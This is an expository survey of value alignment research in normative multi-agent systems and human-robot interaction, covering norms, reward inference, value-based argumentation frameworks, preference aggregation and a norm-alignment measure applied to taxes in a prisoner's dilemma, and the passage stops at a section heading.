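# Value alignment in normative multi-agent systems and human-robot interaction research

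## Two research fields and what each means by value alignment

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial agents whose goals and behaviour agree with human values. Computer scientists use the phrase loosely, and two research communities use it for problems of their own. One studies normative multi-agent systems, which are societies of interacting agents governed by explicit rules. The other studies human-robot interaction, particularly how a person and a robot come to work on a task as a team.

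A robot that carries medicines and linen around a hospital ward at night could drive fast, which gets a painkiller to a patient sooner, or slowly, which lets everyone else sleep. A norms researcher would ask which rules the ward should give its robots, such as a speed limit after ten o'clock with an exception for urgent drugs, and whether the results would serve what patients and staff care about. A robotics researcher would watch the nurse on duty and ask whether this robot weighs speed against quiet as the nurse does, and whether the nurse can tell if it does.

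Researchers who study norms want the rules of a society to fit its values. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, treat alignment as a property that norms have with respect to values. They do so because the alternative, building values into each agent's reasoning, requires full access to the agent's inner workings, and the people who run a multi-agent system often did not build its agents. A hospital that buys robots from several manufacturers, for example, cannot rewrite their software but can set rules for how they use its corridors. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, likewise says that researchers who study a single agent look at its decisions, while those who study a whole system look at its norms.

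In robotics research, alignment runs in two directions. The robot's reward function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, should match the person's, and the person should have an accurate picture of the robot. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, therefore track the user's true values, the robot's estimate of them, and the user's estimate of the robot's current values. Suppose a robot has learned that a nurse prefers quiet, but the nurse still expects it to race down the corridor. The nurse will go on correcting a fault the robot no longer has. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, make the related point that people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding can teach it more efficiently.

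### Norms and values

An agent is a program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in given conditions. Logicians call obligation, permission and prohibition the three deontic operators. On the ward, a robot must stop for a bed with a patient in it, may use the staff lift, and must not exceed walking pace between ten and six. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call the set of norms that a designer puts in force a norm system. The designer has to choose the set as a whole because the norms affect one another. A prohibition on an action rules out an obligation to perform it, and a broad norm can make a narrow one redundant.

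Montes and Sierra use "norm" to mean a prescription that a designer or central authority hands down. They exclude conventions, which the word can also mean in social science: patterns of behaviour that spread through a population without anybody decreeing them. Agents may or may not be able to break a prescription. If the hospital caps the robot's motor at walking pace, the robot cannot go faster, and the norm is "regimented". If the hospital only logs speeds and penalises offenders, the robot can still disobey. Regimentation is often easy in software, which makes it a convenient assumption for models, but it is rare in human life and so describes most real societies poorly.

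In this literature, a value is a general standard, such as fairness or security, for judging actions or states of the world. Much of the field takes the notion from the theory of basic human values that the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. As Montes and Sierra summarise it, values are concepts or beliefs that refer to desirable goals, hold across situations, and serve as criteria for evaluation. People have them because they must meet bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) also takes from Schwartz the idea that values are ordered. In its account, a society adopts a finite set of values, ranks them by importance, and designs norms that foster behaviour in line with them. Individuals also rank values, and may do so differently from their society. A set of values together with its order,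 or with weights of importance, is called a value system. An intensive care unit and a maternity ward might both value promptness and rest but rank them differently, and so end up with different rules for the same robot.

A standard that holds across all situations is too abstract for a program to apply to any one of them. Equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy, but an even split of the chores between partners at home. Value grounding links the abstract value to the features of the world that count for or against it. In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) ground fairness in a mutual-aid community using a rule that a program can check, which is that no member asks for much more help than that member has volunteered. On the ward, "rest" might mean that the noise outside an occupied room rarely passes a certain level. The choice of features matters,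 because a designer who counts only noise has decided that light and interruptions do not matter. Montes and Sierra leave that choice to the designer.

A state is a description of the relevant facts at one moment, and a transition is the change from one state to another when an agent acts. Norms change transitions. Without a speed limit, the order to fetch a painkiller results in the patient having it at once and the neighbours being awake. With the limit, the painkiller arrives later and the corridor is quiet. Sierra and colleagues judge values by consequences, so for them, whether the limit is aligned with rest depends on such states. Serramia and colleagues instead start from the decision maker's own judgement of which values each norm promotes.

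*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* treats values as internal motives and norms as external ones, and describes a system as in equilibrium when the two agree. That equilibrium may not last, because people join and leave and their values and norms change. Somebody must then revise the norms or influence the values.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

Robotics researchers also work with states and transitions, but add probabilities and rewards. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting point, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function that scores states or actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for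 choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward over the long run.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

For the ward robot, φ₁ could measure speed and φ₂ quiet, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set their relative importance. In this field, "values" usually means these weights. Yuan and colleagues cite Schwartz on the role of values in teamwork, but represent a user's values as four percentages that add up to 100, one for each goal of a game. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) explicitly measure value alignment as agreement on goals within a task, though whether task goals count as values is disputed.

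Brown and colleagues define a robot as exactly aligned with a person when its policy is optimal under that person's reward function. The robot's reward function can differ from the person's. For example, doubling every weight in a reward function doesn't change which policy is optimal.

Few nurses could write down the weights behind their decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers such weights from behaviour by searching for a reward function under which a person's actions make sense. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell laid much of the groundwork in 2000 and identified the method's basic difficulty: infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. The learner therefore needs further assumptions, including one about how people make mistakes.

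The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often, but not always. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, trace it to a rule of choice that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and use the common version known as the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks action a, Q(a) is the expected long-run reward after that action, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality coefficient β sets how noisy the choice is, from random at β = 0 to always picking the best action as β approaches infinity.

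An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can learn from this. A fast trip scores 1 for speed and 0.2 for quiet, and a slow trip scores 0.4 for speed and 1 for quiet. A nurse who puts a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on quiet values the fast trip at 0.44 and the slow one at 0.82. With β = 5, this nurse asks for the slow trip 87% of the time, while a nurse with the opposite weights asks for it only 29% of the time. If the robot starts out considering the two nurses equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, one request for a slow trip makes it 75% confident that it works for the nurse who favors quiet, and a second makes it 90% confident.

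The conclusion depends on β. If the robot had assumed β = 1, meaning that the nurse's choices are much noisier, the first request would have moved its estimate only to 57%. The model also treats every error as random. If the nurse asks for slow trips because the button for fast ones is broken, the robot will wrongly infer that the nurse values quiet.

### Where the two fields came from

Research on norms for artificial agents began partly with robots. Montes and Sierra trace prescriptive norms to the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995 to let a team of robots work without conflict. These laws were meant for coordination. The attempt to build moral values into norms is much more recent, and it drew on two other lines of work. In AI and law, Trevor Bench-Capon developed a theory of argument in which the force of a reason depends on the values it promotes. In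 value-sensitive design, engineers work with the people concerned to decide which values a technology ought to serve. Those consultations and evaluations take place outside the running system. Osman and d'Inverno see their own programme as a complement that would check alignment by computer while the system operates.

In robotics, Yuan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who cannot easily interfere with a machine should be sure of the purpose they give it. They combine this with research showing that human teams do better with a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task, roles and goals. The algorithms came from inverse reinforcement learning. In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, formally defined value alignment as a game in which human and robot both receive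 the human's reward, but the robot does not at first know what that reward is. Fisac and colleagues concluded that value alignment is "fundamentally a multi-agent problem", but they had in mind two agents, one of whom decides the objective, rather than a society governed by rules.

The two fields share a reference point in the 23 Asilomar principles for beneficial AI, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Each principle had the support of at least 90% of the participants at a conference. Under the value alignment principle, which Conn (2017) reprints in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, designers should make sure that both the goals and the behaviour of highly autonomous systems agree with human values for as long as the systems operate. Brown and colleagues quote this principle as the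 definition of their subject. In research on norms, *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (2019) cites the Asilomar principles in a study of societies that include AI systems, and Sierra and colleagues open with wording very close to the value alignment principle without citing it.

The principle can accommodate both because it does not define human values or specify whose they are, and a reader may emphasise either goals or behaviour. Researchers Conn interviewed already interpreted it differently. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought the real difficulty was that people from different cultures and backgrounds disagree about what the values are, as the committee that writes the ward's rules might. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 game, wanted robots to stay uncertain about their objectives and to treat what people do as evidence of what those objectives should be, which is a way to approach the problem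 of the robot and the night nurse.

The two fields still use very different vocabularies. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found some that define alignment as the coordination of objective functions, a usage they think likely stems from the 2016 game. They considered the definition in Serramia's work, which is based on preference among norms, "far removed from the others". The fields' mathematics has been easier to combine. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the norms field's idea of a value system with the roboticists' Markov decision processes, and aims to learn both what a value means in a given domain and how each agent ranks it against the rest.

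## Values as reasons in argument: value-based argumentation and practical reasoning

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, because they rank their values differently. Researchers on value-based argumentation start from such disagreements. They treat the value behind an argument as the source of its force, and ask which actions an agent could justify to people with different rankings. On this view, an aligned hospital robot could justify a slow delivery both to nurses who put quiet first and to those who put speed first, or could at least detect that it cannot.

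Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, trace value-based argumentation to two philosophers. Chaïm Perelman, who wrote on law and rhetoric, held that an argument succeeds only if its audience accepts it, and that opponents in court usually disagree about ends and values rather than logic. John Searle explained why such disagreement can be rational. Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a question of fact has a right answer. When people act, however, they try to make the world fit their desires, and they can choose among many possible futures.

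### Arguments, attacks and audiences

The formal work builds on a model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. A Dung framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which, regardless of what the arguments are about. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if its members also counterattack every argument that attacks one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set, and it represents a position that a reasonable person could hold.

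An argumentation framework often has more than one preferred extension. In *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 New York case that Atkinson and Bench-Capon analyse, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone does not give possession, a rule that keeps the law clear. The other was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, since hunting vermin is useful. Each argument attacks the other, so the framework has two preferred extensions and gives no reason to choose between them. If three arguments attack one another in a ring, the only preferred extension is empty, so none of them is accepted.

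In 2002 Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, added a set of values, a function that gives each argument the value it promotes or defends, and a ranking of the values. Each possible ranking is an audience. The central definition separates an attack from a successful attack:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. The court in *Pierson* ranked clarity above useful activity, so the argument from usefulness could not defeat the argument from clarity, and Pierson kept the fox. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give factual arguments the value "truth" and make every audience rank it first, so that no one can dismiss a fact by preferring another value.

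For a given audience, a program can delete the failed attacks and treat what remains as an ordinary Dung framework. If every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values, then somewhere in each cycle an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and deleting that failed attack breaks the cycle. Each audience then has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty and is quick to compute.

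An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if only some do, and indefensible if none does. Unattacked arguments are always objectively acceptable, and Bench-Capon's main result is that some attacked arguments are too. Suppose R1 attacks R2, R2 attacks B, and B attacks R1, where R1 and R2 promote one value and B promotes another. An audience that prefers B's value accepts B because R2's attack on it fails. An audience with the opposite preference accepts R1 because B's attack on it fails. R1 then defeats R2, B's only attacker, so this audience must also accept B.

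Checking every audience takes far more work than checking one, because ten values have more than 3.6 million orderings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete in general, and deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete. So no known method is fast on all frameworks, though some classes of framework are easy.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon tests the theory on a dispute from moral and legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. Bench-Capon sets out six arguments about whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla anything.

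| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A person may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | d, f |
| b | Anyone who infringes another's property rights must make good the loss | Property | a, e |
| c | Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay, since nobody should die of poverty | Life | b |
| d | Poverty is no defence: the law does not excuse even a starving thief | Property | c |
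| e | Hal puts Carla's life at risk by using insulin she may need | Life | a |
| f | Nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's | Life | c |

The first audience ranks life above property, so b's attacks on a and e fail, as does d's attack on c. Nothing else attacks e, so the audience accepts it, and e defeats a. Once a is defeated, nothing defeats d or f. Argument f then defeats c, the only attacker of b, so the audience accepts b, d, e and f.

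For an audience with the reverse ranking, c's attack on b and a's attack on d fail, so b and d stand. Argument b defeats a and e. Only a attacked f, so f stands, and d and f defeat c. This audience accepts b, d and f.

The two audiences disagree only about e. Both reject a and c and conclude that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. Even someone who ranks life first cannot use that ranking to place Hal's life above Carla's.

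The agreement depends on which arguments are available. If Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, argument e no longer applies. An audience that puts life first then accepts a and c, so Hal may take the insulin without paying, while the other audience still accepts b, d and f. Bench-Capon then adds an argument that other diabetics may rely on Carla's stock, a reply that she has plenty, and a rejoinder that Hal could not have known this. With these three additions, every audience accepts b, d and f again. So "objective" means independent of the value ranking for a given set of arguments. Bench-Capon also offers debaters rules of thumb for where to add an argument to change a verdict they dislike.

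### From arguments to actions

A framework of this kind takes its arguments as given. To generate them, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an argumentation scheme, a template for a conclusion that stands until someone raises a question its proponent cannot answer. Their scheme runs: in circumstances R, do action A, to reach circumstances S, which achieve goal G and promote value V. A case for a slow delivery might be that it is night (R), so the robot should drive slowly (A), which keeps the corridor quiet (S), lets patients sleep (G) and promotes their health (V). Keeping S, G and V apart allows a critic to say exactly which step is wrong. There are seventeen critical questions, which fall roughly into five groups:

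| What the critic doubts | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The steps of the argument | Are the circumstances as described? Does the action have these consequences? Do they achieve the goal? Does the goal promote the value? |
| The choice of this action | Is there another way to the same consequences, the same goal or the same value? Does the action rule out another that would promote some other value? |
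| The side effects | Does the action also demote the value, demote another value, or promote another value? |
| Whether the argument makes sense at all | Are the circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal possible? Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Other agents | Could others act so that we end up somewhere else? |

The last question matters because an agent rarely controls the outcome alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent a situation as a diagram of states and label each transition with the values it promotes or demotes. Each transition is a joint action, made up of one action by every agent, so the same action by one agent can lead to several states, depending on what the others do.

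They illustrate this with a debate about how the British government should reduce road deaths. Speed cameras save lives if motorists slow down, but they intrude on privacy and so demote freedom. Driver education also saves lives, but costs money. An audience that ranks the budget first, then life, then freedom, installs cameras. One that ranks the budget first, then freedom, then life, does nothing, because it cannot afford education and will not accept cameras. The motorists' behaviour can change the justification without changing the decision. If the first audience expects them to go on speeding, it still installs cameras, but because they benefit the budget.

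Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, point out that earlier work on predicting others' actions either assumed those actions or argued for them from assumptions about the others' beliefs and values. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, they use only the deciding agent's beliefs and preferences, and borrow from utility-based methods. Their paper *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* recasts expected-utility calculations as arguments and objections. With this approach, a robot need not guess how a nurse ranks speed and quiet, but to calculate expected utility it must still judge how likely each of the nurse's responses is.

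The ultimatum game provides some evidence that value rankings can describe real choices. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In experiments that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite, most proposers offered 40–50%, and about half of responders rejected offers below 30%. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values such as equality, generosity and each player's contentment, and built value profiles for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life. The profiles' predictions came very close to the behaviour observed in fifteen small-scale societies. But they built the profiles years after those results were published, so the match is better evidence that value rankings can describe such behaviour than that they can forecast it.

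The original scheme considers only the next state, a limit that Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out to remove in *Taking the Long View*. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) handle whole plans by adding modal logic, which can express that a condition will hold after a given sequence of actions. A program first checks which plans reach the goal and which values each plan promotes or demotes along the way. Each promoted value yields an argument for the plan, and each demoted value yields an argument that blocks it. Arguments for different plans attack one another, as do arguments for and against the same plan.

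In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy and ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. It can take the ordinary path and cross the road away from the crossing, which promotes privacy but demotes safety. Or it can take the path, use the crossing and step through water, which promotes privacy and safety but may damage the robot. The argument from safety defeats the objection about water, so the robot chooses the third route.

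Oddly, the method would never select a plan that reached the pharmacy without helping or harming any value, because only a promoted value can support a plan. The garden route fails for this reason, because it has an argument against it and none for it.

### When to break a norm

An agent can also use the values behind a norm to decide when to break it. British drivers must keep left, which protects safety and keeps traffic moving. A driver who comes up behind a parked van can obey the rule only by stopping. If the road is clear, pulling out to the right harms nobody and gets the driver past, so breaking the rule serves its purpose better than obeying it. If a car is coming, pulling out is safe only if the other driver brakes, and a driver who ranks safety above progress will wait. The driver's values also bear on how to break the rule, since mounting the pavement would get the driver past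 but put pedestrians at risk.

A regimented norm allows no exceptions, so a robot with a capped motor cannot hurry even when it is carrying a defibrillator. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, represent exceptions with arguments that attack attacks. On a hospital ward, an argument based on the speed limit attacks the argument for hurrying, and an argument based on the emergency attacks that attack. The limit still applies when there is no emergency.

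An agent that may break rules for the sake of its values needs to rank those values in a way that other people can accept. For example, a driver who valued progress over anyone's safety could justify pulling out into traffic. Case law can be a source of rankings, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe systems that extract value preferences from precedents and apply them to new cases. They also note that a court may overturn a precedent because attitudes have changed, so a ranking learned this way can go out of date.

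### Merging several audiences

A hospital committee or a city council contains several audiences, since its members rank values differently. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) compare two ways such a group can reach a collective view. It can merge its members' value rankings and work out which attacks succeed under the merged ranking, or it can vote on each attack directly.

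In one example, three experts debating a ban on diesel cars each rank four values. A points system, the Borda count, combines their rankings and gives economic viability 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. Under the combined ranking, the argument that the city cannot afford more costs defeats the proposal to subsidise electric cars for artisans. The objection that artisans could not afford to replace their cars therefore stands and defeats the case for the ban. A majority vote on each attack gives the same result here.

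Experts who each hold a coherent position can fail to reach one as a group when they decide by majority. Suppose that three arguments, X, Y and Z, all attack one another and promote the values x, y and z respectively. One expert ranks the values x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two of the three think that X defeats Y, two that Y defeats Z, and two that Z defeats X. These majority judgements form a cycle that no ranking of the values could justify, and its only preferred extension is empty.

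Lisowski and colleagues prove that better voting rules cannot fully remove the problem. When there are three or more values, one person dictates the outcome under any rule that always produces a result some ranking justifies, respects unanimous agreement, and decides each attack only by who supports it. The proof uses Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Merging the rankings first always gives a result that some ranking justifies, but two groups whose members agree on exactly the same attacks can end up with different verdicts, because the rankings behind those attacks differ. This cannot happen with one or two values, but with more, dictatorship is the only rule that respects unanimity and always prevents it. A committee that wants a decision it can explain by its values would do better to merge rankings, but its members must then be willing to reveal them.

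### Who supplies the arguments and the labels?

These approaches assume that someone has already listed the arguments and assigned a value to each. Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on both, and admit that this is restrictive. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the choice of values as part of formulating the problem, and report that researchers often use sets of values made for the problem at hand rather than a general list such as Schwartz's. In *States, goals and values* (2016), they extend their model to record agents' differences over what counts as promoting a value. This makes explicit a disagreement that is hidden in the basic framework's assignment of values to arguments, but someone still has to resolve it.

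Giving each argument just one value can also distort a case. In the insulin dispute, argument b is labelled "property", yet it attacks e because replacing the insulin removes the danger to Carla's life. If b were labelled "life" instead, no audience would accept e. The verdict on Hal would stay the same, but the audiences would no longer differ on any point. Other researchers have let an argument appeal to several values, which avoids having to choose one but raises the question of how to compare sets of values.

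A ranking of values also ignores how much each option promotes or demotes them. If safety ranks above rest, a tiny gain in safety outweighs any loss of rest, even a sleepless night for the whole ward. The usual workaround is to describe the options more finely. For the ultimatum game, Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort offers into bands, such as more than half, exactly half and nothing, and label each band separately. This works when somebody knows in advance where the important thresholds lie. Researchers who select norms often use numbers instead to represent how much a value is promoted.

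However, numbers do not have to replace reasons. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2016), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, argue that reasons are more open to criticism than a utility formula, and show formally how their argument-based choices relate to classical decision theory. The ranking of values can be open to criticism too. In the extended frameworks that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, "life matters more than property" becomes an argument that attacks any attack relying on the opposite preference, and opponents can attack it in turn.

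*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an elderly-care robot that combines degrees of duty satisfaction and violation, learned preferences and arguments. The robot has six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or notifying an overseer, and seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty in the current situation. A learning program derives a principle from pairs of actions that ethicists have compared. The principle sets the minimum differences in scores required for one action to be preferred to another. For example, an action might be preferred if it scores at least one point better on harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. After the robot chooses an action, the arguments are used to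 explain the choice.

This answers the complaint about amounts and spares designers from writing the ranking by hand. An ethicist still has to provide the examples from which the robot learns its scores. The ethicists' comparisons come only from cases in which they agree on the relevant duties, the scores and the better action. The method therefore has the least to learn from in cases where reasonable people disagree, which are the cases value-based argumentation started from.

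## Judging norms by the states they lead to

Value-based argumentation needs somebody to label each argument with the value it promotes, and methods for choosing norms have usually needed a similar label for each norm. Researchers often use functions to supply these labels but, as *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes, seldom say how to calculate them. The paper names Sierra and colleagues as the exception. They calculate a norm's alignment from the states of the world that follow when the norm is in force. To test whether a night-time speed limit promotes rest, they would simulate the ward with the limit and check whether patients' rest improves from one state to the next.

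### From a value to a score for a norm

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, actions, and transitions, where each transition leads from a state s to a state s′ through an action. They represent a value as a preference function, Prf(s, s′), which returns a number from −1 to 1. The number is positive if s′ is better than s with respect to that value, negative if it is worse, and zero if the two are equally good. Each agent has its own function, so two nurses who both value rest can score the same change differently. A group can average its members' scores, but if it combines them in another way, the result may depend on whether it combines across people or across values first.

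A state's score for a value should depend only on the features that ground that value. For equality between women and men, these could include equal pay and equal parental leave. Sierra and colleagues leave the exact formula to whoever applies the method.

Norms change transitions: under a 20% income tax, for example, payday adds only 80% of a salary to a worker's money. Applying a norm n to every transition produces a new "normative world". A path through that world is a chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended, and the norm's degree of alignment with value v is the average preference over all transitions of all paths:

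Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) / (total number of transitions in those paths)

A large world has too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues also give a sampled version. A program draws x random paths of l steps each, adds up the preferences, and divides by x·l to get a norm's score. The relative alignment of two norms is the score of the first minus the score of the second.

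### Three taxes on a prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues try this out on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. They compare no tax with two others. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The proportional tax takes a third of everything. The players' gains after tax are:

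| | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

A state consists of the players' accumulated winnings, x and y. Under the strictest reading of equality, a transition's score depends on how much it reduces relative inequality, I = |x − y| / max(x, y).

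Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, and only the second player defects in the second round. Without a tax, the totals go from (6, 6) to (6, 15), so inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, or 0.6. Under the incremental tax, they go from (3, 3) to (3, 7), and inequality rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. Under the one-third tax, they go from (4, 4) to (4, 10), and inequality again rises to 0.6. A proportional tax shrinks both totals by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. On this measure, it is no more egalitarian than no tax, even though it narrows the gap from 9 to 6.

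Sierra and colleagues also try three other preference functions for "equality", in which the player's own gain counts. Let g be the player's gain in the round as a share of that player's new total, let h be the same for the other player, and let I′ be the inequality after the round. The four functions score the untaxed second round above very differently:

| Reading of "equality" | Preference | First player's score | Second player's score |
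|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | I − I′ | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Own gain, reduced by inequality | (1 − I′)·g | 0 | 0.24 |
| Own gain compared with the other's | (g − h)/2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Own gain, whatever happens to equality | g | 0 | 0.6 |

To compare the taxes, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. In each of the cases below, one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. They judged every case from the first player's side:

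| Reading | First always cooperates | First always defects | Second always cooperates | Second always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie |
| Own gain, reduced by inequality | All tie | All tie | All tie | Incremental best, others tie |
| Own gain compared with the other's | All tie | All tie | All tie | Incremental best, others tie |
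| Own gain only | No tax best, then one-third, then incremental | No tax and incremental tie, one-third level or behind | All tie | No tax and incremental tie, one-third behind |

When both players chose at random, the three taxes tied on every reading of equality. A strict egalitarian favors the incremental tax whenever one player always makes the same move. Someone with one of the two middle readings favors it only when that player always defects, in which case the tax falls on the other player's larger winnings. Which norm counts as aligned therefore depends heavily on the formula used for "equality".

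The rankings also don't show how small some differences are. If both players start with nothing, the incremental tax ranks first in the table's first case by only about 0.003, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some results in the bottom row are puzzling. All four formulas depend only on ratios, so the one-third tax should always tie with no tax when both players start with nothing. The reported differences must come from something the formulas do not show, perhaps the players' starting wealth.

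The equality score also does not measure the earnings lost to the incremental tax, which disappear from the model. Under that tax, two cooperators earn 3 each, the same as two defectors, so cooperation no longer makes anyone better off.

### Repaired harms and unlikely paths

The strict reading of equality has a further limitation, which it shares with any preference that is a difference between the scores of two states. Suppose that Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s), where u(s) says how good a state is. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the preferences add up to:

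[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(sₙ) − u(sₙ₋₁)] = u(sₙ) − u(s₀)

Every intermediate state cancels out when the preferences are added up. If the second player exploits the first in one round and the first exploits the second in the next, the untaxed totals go from (6, 6) to (6, 15) to (15, 15). The preferences are −0.6 and +0.6, which add up to zero, the same as for two rounds of cooperation. Similarly, a hospital patient who spends the night in pain and gets relief at dawn would add as much to a norm's score as one who was comfortable throughout.

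*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the definition for AI safety researchers, using the example of a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, because nothing changes. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. These scores rank the two norms correctly, but a norm that kept an unsafe car permanently unsafe would also score 0, so the score is only informative for comparing norms that start from the same state.

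Sierra and colleagues' definition allows other kinds of preference, so a designer can avoid the problem by scoring each state the system reaches instead of each change. They also suggest looking at how much preferences fluctuate along a path, or giving some states more weight.

Another weakness of the definition is that it gives every path the same weight. A path to an accident counts equally whether a robot takes it every night or once in a century. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real transitions are not equally likely, and propose weighting them by probability when the probabilities are known. A simulation with realistic agents would do this automatically, because likely paths would appear more often in the sample.

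Sierra and colleagues say they think of norms as working through incentives, and the assumption of random choice matters particularly for such norms, because a player who chooses at random does not respond to a tax. If both players tried to win as much as possible in each round, they would always defect, because defecting earns more under all three taxes, whatever the other player does. Their totals would stay equal, and the incremental tax would lose its advantage.

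### When agents choose strategies to serve their values

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, ask which strategies players would settle on if each wanted to serve a value. They score equality by the state each round reaches, from −1, when one player has everything, to 1, when the players' totals are equal. A round in which one player exploits the other therefore counts even if a later round evens out the totals. They score personal gain as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 for winnings of 0, 3, 6 and 9, respectively.

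An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can improve its alignment with its own value by changing strategy alone. It adapts the Nash equilibrium from game theory by replacing payoffs with alignment. Alignment is Pareto optimal if no other set of strategies would improve it for one agent without worsening it for another.

Montes and Sierra first let each player cooperate with a fixed probability. If both value equality, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, so two players who always defect are as well aligned as two who always cooperate. If both value personal gain, they always defect, as in the ordinary game. They also always defect if one values gain and the other equality, because the egalitarian copies the defector to keep their totals equal. Mutual cooperation would also keep their totals equal and would make the player who values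 gain better off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

The results change when one player can react to the previous round, for example by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Both players end up cooperating if the reactive player values equality, even if the other cares only about gain, and both end up defecting if the reactive player values gain, even if the other values equality. A value's effect on a society therefore depends on who holds it and which strategies they have. Montes and Sierra did not add taxes or fines to this model, and they left open when an alignment equilibrium exists.

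### Searching for norms automatically

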